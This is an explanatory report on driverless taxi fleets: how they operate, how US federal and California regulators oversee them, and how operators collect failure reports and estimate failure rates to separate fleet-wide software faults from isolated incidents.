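# Finding fleet-wide failures, controlling data access and limiting permissions in driverless vehicle fleets

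## How driverless fleets work and who oversees them

A driverless fleet is a group of cars, mostly taxis, that one company operates with nobody at the wheel. A passenger orders a ride on a phone, and an empty car arrives and drives itself to the destination. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States, where Tesla and Amazon's Zoox compete with it. In China the largest operator is Apollo Go, part of the internet company Baidu, and Pony.ai is one of its rivals. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

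### One trip

The driver on such a trip is the *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving under stated conditions. Waymo fits its ADS to existing car models. Zoox builds its own vehicle, with seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

A Waymo car combines a detailed, pre-made map with live sensor readings to work out where it is and what is around it. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes the main sensors, which are cameras and lidar. Lidar measures distances with laser light to build a picture of the surroundings. When a road crew closes a lane, the map is out of date and the system has to rely on recognising cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures, which it still does unreliably.

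The software uses the combined picture to estimate what other road users will do next, choose a path and convert it into commands to the wheels and brakes, many times a second. This moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road is the *dynamic driving task*. It includes slowing down because a ball has rolled out between parked cars, but not deciding to go to the airport. Companies organise the computation differently. Tesla trains an "end-to-end" neural network on video of human driving, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. One learned model therefore covers the steps from camera image to driving command.

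The trip has to stay inside the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which the company designed the ADS, such as places, road types, speeds, hours and weather. If the ADS cannot continue, it should bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, much as a person with a flat tyre rolls onto the shoulder and switches on the hazard lights. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), California requires manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach this condition, and how a vehicle comes to a controlled stop when a failure leaves the ADS unable to reach it.

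Throughout the trip the car stays connected to the operator's centre. California has required this connection since 2018, and it must carry the vehicle's location and status and let a remote operator talk with the passengers. Staff at the centre can also advise the ADS when it cannot determine what its sensors have detected. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about whether the bus had its signals on. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the ADS, which did all of the driving, took the car past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

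The car also records data as it drives. California's rules give some idea of what it records. When a police officer has reported a driverless car for a violation, the state may ask the manufacturer for video of the stop, the car's speed and acceleration, and its distance from objects in its path. A full set of cameras and lidars produces too much raw data to send over a mobile network, so a car typically keeps most of it on its own drives and uploads only a small part on the road, such as its position, its status and short clips around unusual events. The operator can copy more at the depot or let newer recordings overwrite it. Which recordings survive therefore depends largely on settings the operator chose beforehand.

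### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Some cars that appear to drive themselves still need a human driver. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) in October 2026, and MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) notes that it requires the driver's active supervision. This is Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The car steers and controls its speed, but the human must watch the road the whole time and remains the driver. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within specified areas or conditions, and nobody has to take over.

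When a part such as a camera fails in a Level 2 car, the driver must take over, whereas in a Level 4 car the automated driving system (ADS) must handle the failure itself and stop safely. Tesla operates the Model Y at both levels.

A car with a safety driver may still be one that the company intends to run at Level 4. Tesla runs such cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and leaves their trips out of its driverless mileage. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) attributes the safety drivers to California law, while Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes them to Tesla's unwillingness to give the state its data. The two explanations are compatible, because California requires a permit to remove the driver and permits come with reporting duties.

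### How large the fleets are

Operators count cars and distances in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Waymo's vehicle count is the most reliable because it comes from a November 2026 recall that covered every driverless vehicle the company had, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo reports distance in "rider-only" miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues use that term for driving with no human driver, either in the car or remote. The total comes from five cities and grows by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

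Tesla's figures need more care. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) took its vehicle count from the public register of vehicles that Texas allows to run without a driver. That register may include cars that are not in service, and it omits Tesla's cars in Florida. Tesla's own safety page showed a little over 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026. On 2 December the company claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included supervised driving. If it did not, the fleet averaged about 150,000 miles a day over those six weeks. Well over a thousand busy taxis could cover that distance, but it would be a sharp increase, so the 3.1 million figure is safer to use.

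Baidu (2026) likewise reports "autonomous" kilometres without limiting them to cars with nobody at the wheel, so its total should not be compared with Waymo's. Pony.ai's vehicle count comes from its stock exchange announcement, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026), which also gives a target of 3,500 vehicles by the end of the year.

| Operator | Vehicles | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
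| Waymo | 4,488 (November 2026) | 271.3 million rider-only miles (to June 2026) | Rivers; Waymo |
| Tesla | 1,302 registered in Texas (11 November 2026) | 3.1 million driverless miles (22 January to 18 October 2026) | Tesla Mag; TecnoAndroid |
| Zoox | no figure | no figure; over 1 million riders (November 2026) | Los Angeles Times |
| Apollo Go | no figure | over 390 million autonomous km, or about 242 million miles (to 31 October 2026) | Baidu |
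| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September 2026) | no figure | Pony AI |

Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news site Semafor). It had 4,488 in late November, so the first target looks out of reach.

### Why a fleet differs from the same number of drivers

In a taxi company with 4,488 human drivers, each driver has different habits, and one driver's bad night's sleep affects only that driver. Waymo's cars all run one of two generations of the same ADS, so a mistake in the software is present in every car that runs it. Such a mistake can produce a *systematic failure*, which has a cause shared by the fleet and recurs whenever the same conditions recur.

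In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could treat a harmless rounding difference between two numbers as a sign that the car was not where it should be. The automated driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Because the fault was in shared code, the recall covered all three vehicles that ran it.

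Driverless fleets can cover enough distance to reveal rare faults. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will encounter a fault that occurs once in a million miles about 50 times between quarterly reports. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than eighty years to encounter it once.

Human drivers also repeat one another's mistakes. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus that morning. Nobody could correct those drivers all at once, but an operator can correct a fleet by sending new software to every car. Waymo did this after a crash on 8 May 2026, in which one of its cars had stopped for an officer directing traffic and moved off again when other vehicles hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) dates the first updates to mid-September, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed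 freeway lanes, manual traffic control* dates the last to 6 November. The first update came four months after the crash and distribution then took under two months, so sending out the fix was faster than working out what to send. Any new error in an update would spread as widely as the fix.

A third difference is that the operator owns the cars and so holds nearly all the evidence of what they did. After an ordinary collision there are two drivers with separate accounts and perhaps separate insurers. On 2 October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California withdrew Cruise's permit following claims that the company had shown officials the video but paused it before the dragging.

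Because one software release puts the same driver into thousands of cars, the operator needs good reason to trust it before deploying it. Operators usually set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A school planning a swimming trip makes a small safety case when it writes down why the trip is safe enough and attaches the lifeguards' certificates and the pupils' swimming test results. Waymo says it judges readiness by its safety case and uses its published crash statistics as a check afterward. The argument depends on the quality of its evidence, which is assembled by the same company that wants to launch.

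### Who oversees the fleets

In the United States, federal and state agencies share oversight, and no single agency approves an entire driverless fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle itself. A manufacturer may put a car on the road without prior approval if it certifies that the car meets federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Clubic reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab within hours of the first paid rides in September 2026, because the standards call for a steering wheel and pedals, which the Cybercab lacks. NHTSA also collects the crash reports that operators must file, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. A *recall* is the formal process for declaring and remedying a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, so the vehicles seldom need to go to a workshop.

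The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce. Both the NTSB and NHTSA investigated the school bus violations in Austin. NHTSA opened a defect evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified it of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB continued to look for the cause, with the school district and Waymo as parties to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

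States decide who may drive on their roads. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. In June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver and six had received permits to test without one. Under rules of 28 April 2026, an ordinary car needs 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can qualify for driverless testing. The same rules gave the DMV the power to limit a fleet without shutting it down, by imposing an *operational restriction* such as fewer vehicles, fewer roads, shorter hours or a required person on board. The DMV used this power in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways, after three of the company's taxis had driven into one closed construction zone near Burlingame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The order led Waymo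 to stop freeway service in other states as well.

In California, companies also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock in August 2023, and it collects the trip data used to count Waymo's rides. Cities have much less say. When San Francisco's transportation authority wanted to stop Waymo from expanding its commercial service across the city in January 2023, it had to write to the commission and ask it to refuse permission.

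Other jurisdictions rely more on advance permission. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government authorisation of self-driving vehicles. Baidu and Lyft plan to offer driverless Apollo Go rides in London in 2027 but still await regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). The European Union requires approval before sale even for driver assistance, and Clubic reported in October 2026 that an EU vote on Tesla's supervised system was due in December. In China, operators obtain permits city by city, as Pony.ai did in April 2026 for its service in Guangzhou.

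Whichever agency is responsible shares three tasks with the operator: finding faults that the cars have in common, limiting what the cars may do unsupervised, and controlling the data they record. The first two tasks depend on the third because the recordings that reveal a fault also show people who happened to be in the street.

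## Collecting reports of failures across a fleet

An operator learns of a fault in its automated driving system (ADS) one incident at a time, through several channels. The car may save a recording, a remote employee or passenger may report something odd, a crash may require the company to notify a regulator, a police officer may fill in a form, or a stranger may post a video. An analyst building a monitoring system from scratch would set up these channels in roughly that order, because the operator controls the early ones and can apply them to every mile, while the later ones depend on somebody happening to be there.

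### Recordings that the vehicle saves

Newer recordings may overwrite older ones, so the car needs rules for what to keep. A *trigger* is a rule that copies the last few minutes of data to permanent storage when some condition is met, and usually also alerts the operator. Obvious conditions are an impact, a swerve, hard braking, an internal fault message, a stop in a minimal risk condition and a request for remote help.

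California makes collisions a compulsory trigger for saving data. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, two sets of rules that took effect in April 2026, both require a separate recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. The recorder must hold the data in read-only form, and the company must preserve it for three years. The rules don't guarantee a recording of a mistake made a minute before the impact, such as choosing the wrong lane, or of any failure that doesn't end in a collision.

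The testing rules also define a hard-braking event, and the definition is a good model for writing triggers. An event qualifies if the ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration of a falling object) for at least 0.5 seconds, the car slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), and the road has a posted limit of 35 mph or more.

At a constant deceleration *a*, a car loses 3 m/s in 3/*a* seconds. The shortest braking that counts therefore lasts 0.5 seconds or 3/*a* seconds, whichever is longer:

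*t* = max(0.5, 3/*a*)

A braking event counts once it has lasted 0.5 seconds and the car has lost 3 m/s. At 6 m/s², the car meets both conditions at the same time. At just over 5 m/s², it has lost only about 2.5 m/s after 0.5 seconds, so it has to keep braking until about 0.6 seconds. At 8 m/s², it has lost 3 m/s after 0.375 seconds, but the event does not count until 0.5 seconds, when the loss is 4 m/s.

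This definition excludes some alarming braking. A car that brakes at a steady 4.9 m/s² from 35 mph stops in 3.2 seconds and 25 metres but records no event. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² for 0.4 seconds also records no event. No braking counts on a residential street with a 25 mph limit, however hard it is.

For each braking event, the company must report the location, the distance to the object that triggered it, the closing speed and the type of object, which can be recorded as "no recognized object". Ten such records from the same few metres of road would suggest that the cars are braking for something that is not there, perhaps a reflection or an error in the map.

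A braking trigger detects a reaction, so it misses cases where the car should have reacted but did not. For example, a car that fails to recognise a stop sign drives past it smoothly, with no fault message and no impact. Lowering the trigger's thresholds would not catch this failure and would mostly save more recordings of ordinary driving for people to review. Finding such mistakes requires a source of information that does not depend on the car's own perception of the road.

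### Remote staff, riders and emergency crews

Remote staff supply some of that information, because each request for their help records a difficulty that the ADS recognised. The requests reach the operator within seconds and are easy to sort by place and subject. If forty requests in a week come from one junction with temporary traffic lights, an engineer knows to investigate that junction.

Like the triggers, the log of requests misses errors that the ADS makes with high confidence, because the ADS does not request help in those cases. The remote agent's answer can also be wrong, as it was with the school bus in Austin. If the log records only that the agent answered and the car drove on, such a case looks like a success. Operators therefore need to review a sample of requests that ended smoothly and give remote staff a simple way to flag events that bothered them.

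Passengers notice problems that no trigger was written to detect, such as a car that hesitates in the middle of a turn or passes uncomfortably close to a cyclist. They can tell remote staff at once or complain afterwards. Many complaints will be about comfort or the drop-off point. Passengers also miss problems while looking at their phones, and the car is empty for part of the day.

A complaint is far more useful when the analyst can match it to a recording, but the recording may be gone by the time anyone reads the complaint. An operator can prevent this by having the system automatically identify the trip as soon as a complaint arrives and send the car a command to keep the data from that period.

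Police officers and firefighters are another early source of failure reports. Since 1 July 2026, California has required operators of driverless cars to certify that they run a dedicated emergency telephone line and answer it within 30 seconds. An officer standing beside the car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice device. A firefighter who calls because a car has stopped across a hose is reporting a failure as it happens. If the person who answers frees the car but doesn't record the failure, the operator gains little from the call in the long run.

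### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

A company can keep the information described so far to itself, but it must report certain crashes to the federal government under the *Standing General Order*, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). NHTSA signed the current version, the Third Amended order, on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June.

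It applies to crashes on publicly accessible US roads in which the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover between automated and manual control, and for confusion about which is in charge. Without this allowance, a crash would be left out of the record if the system switched itself off just before impact. The window would cover a crash like Pony.ai's in 2021, which happened within 2.5 seconds of the ADS shutting down. If the ADS shuts down in a traffic lane and another vehicle hits the car 45 seconds later, the crash falls outside the window.

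A company has five calendar days to report a crash with any of these features:

- a death
- a person taken to hospital for treatment
- an airbag deployment
- a vehicle towed away
- a strike on a vulnerable road user, meaning anybody who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels

Companies must include other ADS crashes with property damage in a monthly report, due on the fifteenth of the following month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS car was the only vehicle involved, or the ADS car struck another vehicle or an object. For Level 2 driver-assistance systems, companies do not have to file monthly reports or report a crash merely because a vehicle was towed.

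The definition of a crash requires a physical impact, but the driverless car does not have to be part of it if the car's steering, braking or acceleration contributed. For example, a driverless taxi that brakes abruptly and causes the driver behind to swerve into a lamp post counts as having been in a crash.

Both deadlines run from the day the company has *notice* of the crash. Information in any form and from any source, such as a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story, counts as notice, even if the company has not yet verified it. NHTSA wants the report while the evidence is fresh, so early reports contain errors and gaps. The company has to correct these in an update if it learns something materially different.

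According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), earlier, stricter versions of the reporting rules gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. Companies also had to report every ADS crash, however slight, and file a monthly report even when nothing had happened. If a carmaker, a software developer and an operator all knew of the same crash, each had to report it. The agency estimates that complying with the current version takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

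Extending the reporting deadline from one day to five probably does little harm. NHTSA notes that its own follow-up often began several days after a report, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. Ending the empty monthly report matters more, because an outsider who finds no entry for a company can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version did little about underreporting.

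The $1,000 threshold also makes it harder to find faults shared by the whole fleet. It excludes many cases in which somebody drove into a stationary robotaxi. Most of these provide no information about the software, but a series of gentle rear-end collisions could be the first sign that the cars stop where other drivers do not expect it. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and relies on the more serious crashes, complaints and news stories to reveal the problem. The operator has data on all the minor cases and should keep counting them.

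The public can download the reports, but in less detail than NHTSA sees. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company may ask the agency to withhold three fields: the version of the ADS, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. An outside analyst would most want these fields to judge whether two crashes had the same cause. The public files also give the month of a crash but not the day.

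The order does not collect mileage or fleet size, so the reports show how many crashes occurred but can't be used alone to calculate crash rates. A company may report more crashes because its cars drive more or because they transmit better data. Differences in data transmission have the strongest effect among privately owned Level 2 cars, whose manufacturers may never learn of a crash. Driverless fleets generally have good recording and a live connection, so their reports should be more complete.

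The order needed renewed approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2026. A federal agency may not collect information of this kind without OMB approval, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid OMB control number. OMB had last approved the collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. In a notice dated 26 May 2026, NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate the approval for another three years and kept the order's content unchanged, although most commenters had proposed changes. The agency was also planning a permanent regulation to replace the order but had not yet published a proposal. To check whether the duty binds a company on a given date, readers can look up control number 2127-0754 in OMB's public register.

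California's rules require companies to send the DMV the full federal crash report for every reportable crash in the state, by the federal deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, the June 2025 requirements continue to apply in California. The state also still requires companies with no crashes to file a report saying so.

### What California collects besides crashes

California's new rules also cover failures that don't involve a collision. A company's duties depend on whether it is testing its cars or has deployed them as a service to the public.

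| Report | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Copy of the federal report, on federal deadlines | Same |
| Miles driven by the ADS | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly, when a test driver takes over | Quarterly, but defined by takeovers at Level 3 |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless tests | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report; 12 months of history with the first application |
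| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Same |

According to a California DMV (2026) memo to manufacturers, monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly report was due by 30 September. By early December, the state had therefore received at most one round of quarterly reports, which is not enough to show a trend.

The testing reports replace the industry's best-known statistic, the annual count of *disengagements* that companies used to file. A disengagement occurred when a test driver took control from the ADS because of a technical failure or some other concern. The figures that the California DMV released in February 2026 covered more than 9 million test miles over the 12 months to November 2025, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous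 Vehicle Regulations* described the change, then still a draft, as a move to reporting by incident.

There were good reasons to drop the old count. It measured the driver's caution along with the car's ability, so careful companies looked worse than bold ones, and a company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervened. The count was also meaningless for cars with no driver to take over, and those were the fleets that mattered most. Finally, an annual report was far too slow for software that changes every few weeks.

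The new unit of reporting is the *system failure*, a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, even if it only degrades performance. A company that tests with drivers must report every takeover in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicted that the car would have coped. For each failure, the company gives the time, the location to four decimal places of latitude and longitude (about 11 metres), the category of cause, and an explanation that a non-technical person can follow. These details are enough to show whether the same failure keeps happening at the same junction.

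Some cases may also go unreported. A test driver sometimes takes over because the car is about to do something unwise, even though every component is working. Whether this counts as a malfunction is debatable, and a company that reads the definition narrowly would report fewer cases.

Operators of deployed robotaxi fleets must file the system-failure report but will normally have nothing to put in it. The report covers takeovers by a "fallback-ready user", which a robotaxi doesn't have. This is the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car, who may look away from the road but must take over when the system alerts them.

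The report on immobilizations is more informative for a robotaxi service. A *vehicle immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The operator reports how many minutes the car was stopped, what staff tried, and how they removed it. The operator also reports whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on railway tracks.

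The form also includes a question about cars of the same company that got stuck at the same time within 50 metres of each other. This question is the most useful for finding shared faults, because one cause can stop many cars at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did to Waymo's cars in December 2025.

The definition does not depend on how long the car is stopped. A car that an employee drives away after three minutes counts as immobilized, but one that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then drives off by itself does not. It is less clear whether a car counts if a remote assistant frees it with advice. It seems to fall outside the definition, because nobody retrieved or drove it, but the form lists a remote assistant's command as one way a stop can end. Until the DMV clarifies this, two companies with identical stops could file different totals. An operator that wants to know how often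 its cars obstruct traffic should log every stop in a lane that lasts longer than a fixed time, however it ends.

The other weakness is that reports are infrequent. If a deployed car gets stuck on 1 October, the operator need not report it until 31 December, whereas the same event in a driverless test would be due in mid-November. Services that carry the public are on the slower schedule, though someone looking for fleet-wide faults would want them on the faster one. The slower schedule does spare large operators some paperwork, and the DMV can demand information sooner if an incident concerns it.

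### Police notices

A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so since 1 July 2026 California officers who see one break a traffic law have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged.

The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the driving appeared to endanger others. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers and may also hand it to an employee who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

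The separate copy to the DMV is a useful safeguard because it lets the regulator check whether the company passed the notice on. Traffic stops have no such check. The rule also does not define receipt, so it is unclear whether the time limit starts when the officer puts the paper into an empty car or when an employee finds it. A careful operator would have remote staff log the stop as it happens and count from that time.

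A police notice can reveal illegal driving that caused no crash, which won't appear in the quarterly reports or in reports under the federal order. It comes from a trained observer with no stake in the company's statistics. But officers see only a tiny share of a fleet's driving, and more of it in busy districts than on quiet streets. The number of notices depends heavily on where the police are and how willing they are to fill in the form. A rise in notices may result from a change in policing, and a lack of notices is weak evidence that the cars obey the law.

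### Cameras and complaints from outside

Dashcams, doorbells, phones and traffic cameras record driverless cars all day, and can capture a failure even if the ADS does not detect its own mistake or the operator does not disclose it. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo cars passing them illegally. Permanently mounted cameras like these are especially useful because they record the same kind of encounter every day, and so can show that a failure recurs.

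Casual footage is less systematic. People film what looks strange, so a car stuck across tram lines is more likely to be filmed than one that passes a cyclist too closely at night. The video often starts after the important part. It cannot show what the sensors detected, and several clips of one event may be mistaken for separate events. It is most useful for finding the car's own recording. An operator can make this easier with a public reporting form that asks for the place, the time and the number on the car.

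Outside reports also have legal effects. Because notice under the federal order can come from any source, a news story about an alleged crash may start the operator's five-day reporting period. NHTSA uses public complaints submitted through its Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, along with police reports and press coverage, to check whether companies have reported what they should. The DMV may open an inquiry based on a credible report from the public or one posted on a publicly accessible platform, and may ask the company to identify every incident of the same type.

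### Events that produce no report

The following table compares the thresholds through examples. In each example, the vehicle is a driverless taxi already in commercial service in California, and nobody is hurt.

| Event | Federal crash report | Operator's report to California |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi clips a parked van and causes $400 of damage | Monthly | Copy of the federal report |
| Another car bumps the stationary taxi and causes $400 of damage | None | None |
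| The taxi runs a red light and hits nothing | None | None, unless an officer issues a notice |
| The taxi brakes hard for no reason on a 45 mph road and hits nothing | None | None |
| The taxi blocks a lane for 20 minutes, then drives off by itself | None | None, unless an officer issues a notice |
| The taxi blocks a lane for 20 minutes until an employee drives it away | None | Quarterly |

Running a red light is the most serious omission, since only luck keeps it from causing a fatal crash. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect near misses, but NHTSA declined because this would burden companies further. It also prefers a test that leaves companies little room for judgement. Whether two objects touched is usually clear, but engineers can argue at length about what counts as a near miss.

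European rules leave more to the manufacturer's judgement. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars with a driver, requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle type. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 places a similar duty on manufacturers of fully automated vehicles. Running a red light without a collision could count as critical under that wording, but the manufacturer is the first to decide whether it does.

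## Telling a systematic failure from isolated events

A single report rarely shows whether a failure is systematic or isolated. A robotaxi that clips a kerb may have been avoiding a mattress in the road, or its software may judge kerbs to be ten centimetres farther away than they are. To find out, an analyst groups similar events, works out how often they occur, replays them, looks for the cause and then searches for unreported cases.

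### Grouping events by situation and software version

Events belong together if the cars faced the same situation, whatever the outcome. Two illegal passes of a stopped school bus form a group even if only one led to a citation, whereas two scraped bumpers may have nothing in common. NHTSA grouped events by situation when it investigated Waymo's school bus violations. Its letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covers any pass of a bus that is about to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, and any pass while the stop arm is out. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the coordinates, the local time, the time of any request for remote help, and the version of the automated driving system in enough detail to capture every update.

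The software version matters because an update often introduces a fault. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the school bus fault to a release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The ADS already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the ADS predicts other road users' behaviour, and the new predictions sometimes led it to treat the car as blocking the stopped bus and drive on past the stop arm. Counting these passes by release would have shown a jump in September that a yearly average would have hidden. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increased rate of such passes.

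An update can also change how dangerous a fault is. Avride, another developer, recalled software that could steer a car sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), older versions could do this with little warning, leaving the human supervisor on board less time to take over.

Events that look alike may still have different causes. The Austin car that passed a school bus on 12 January 2026 did so after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, so better predictions might not have prevented the event. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's account, in which a car yields and then moves off, cannot explain many of the cases caught on video, because those cars never visibly slowed. NHTSA's later finding that most of the incidents came after the fix strengthens his objection. Analysts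 should treat a group of similar events as a working guess and split it as soon as the evidence points to two causes.

A group can also be too broad. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of "unexpected driving behaviors" by Waymo cars, according to its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). That category was enough to start an inquiry, but an engineer could not tell from the rate of such behaviors where to look.

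### Choosing the exposure

An analyst needs the *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a failure, to turn a count of failures into a rate. For illegal passes of school buses, each opportunity is an encounter with a stopped bus, so miles driven at two in the morning or during the summer holidays add no exposure. If an operator doubled its night service, violations per mile would fall even though the cars behaved no better around buses.

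NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. In a later investigation of a collision near a school, it asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply to the later request, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate per school-zone trip.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave a partial figure in January 2026, saying that the company's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). These encounters could include a bus moving in the next lane, which does not test the stopping rule. Counting such cases would make the violation rate look lower than it is.

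Peña also said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman concluded the opposite from Austin's figures, which showed 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. But a taxi drives much further than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that the fleet had about 2,000 cars and drove about two million miles a week. That is about 1,000 miles per car, more than four times the weekly average for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold, and counting encounters with school buses could narrow or widen it.

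School Bus Fleet cites a 2025 survey that put illegal passes nationwide at about 39.3 million a year, but that count also comes without the number of encounters needed to calculate a rate.

### Estimating a rate from a few events

Suppose that events occur independently, at an average rate *r* per unit of exposure. Over an exposure *E*, the expected number is λ = *rE*, and the *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of exactly *k* events:

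P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

In an invented example, a fault occurs once per 5 million miles in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. Over eight weeks the fleet drives 16 million miles, so λ = 16/5 = 3.2. The probability of at least three events is

1 − e^(−3.2) (1 + 3.2 + 3.2²/2) ≈ 0.62

If the reporting channels catch only a third of the events, λ falls to about 1.07 and the probability of receiving at least three reports in eight weeks falls to about 9%. An operator that waits for three reports before investigating would usually still be waiting after eight weeks. The probability of receiving at least one report is about 66%, which is a reason to take the first report seriously.

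In October 2025, NHTSA had one media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Based on the fleet's mileage and its own discussions with Waymo, the agency judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

A rate estimated from few events is very uncertain. If the analyst in the example sees three events in 16 million miles, the best estimate is one event per 5.3 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 26 million miles to one per 1.8 million.

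With no events at all, the analyst can still set an upper limit on the rate. If each encounter has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, after 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no detected violation, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. This holds only if any violation would have been detected. If the detection channels catch only a third of violations, the limit is three times as high.

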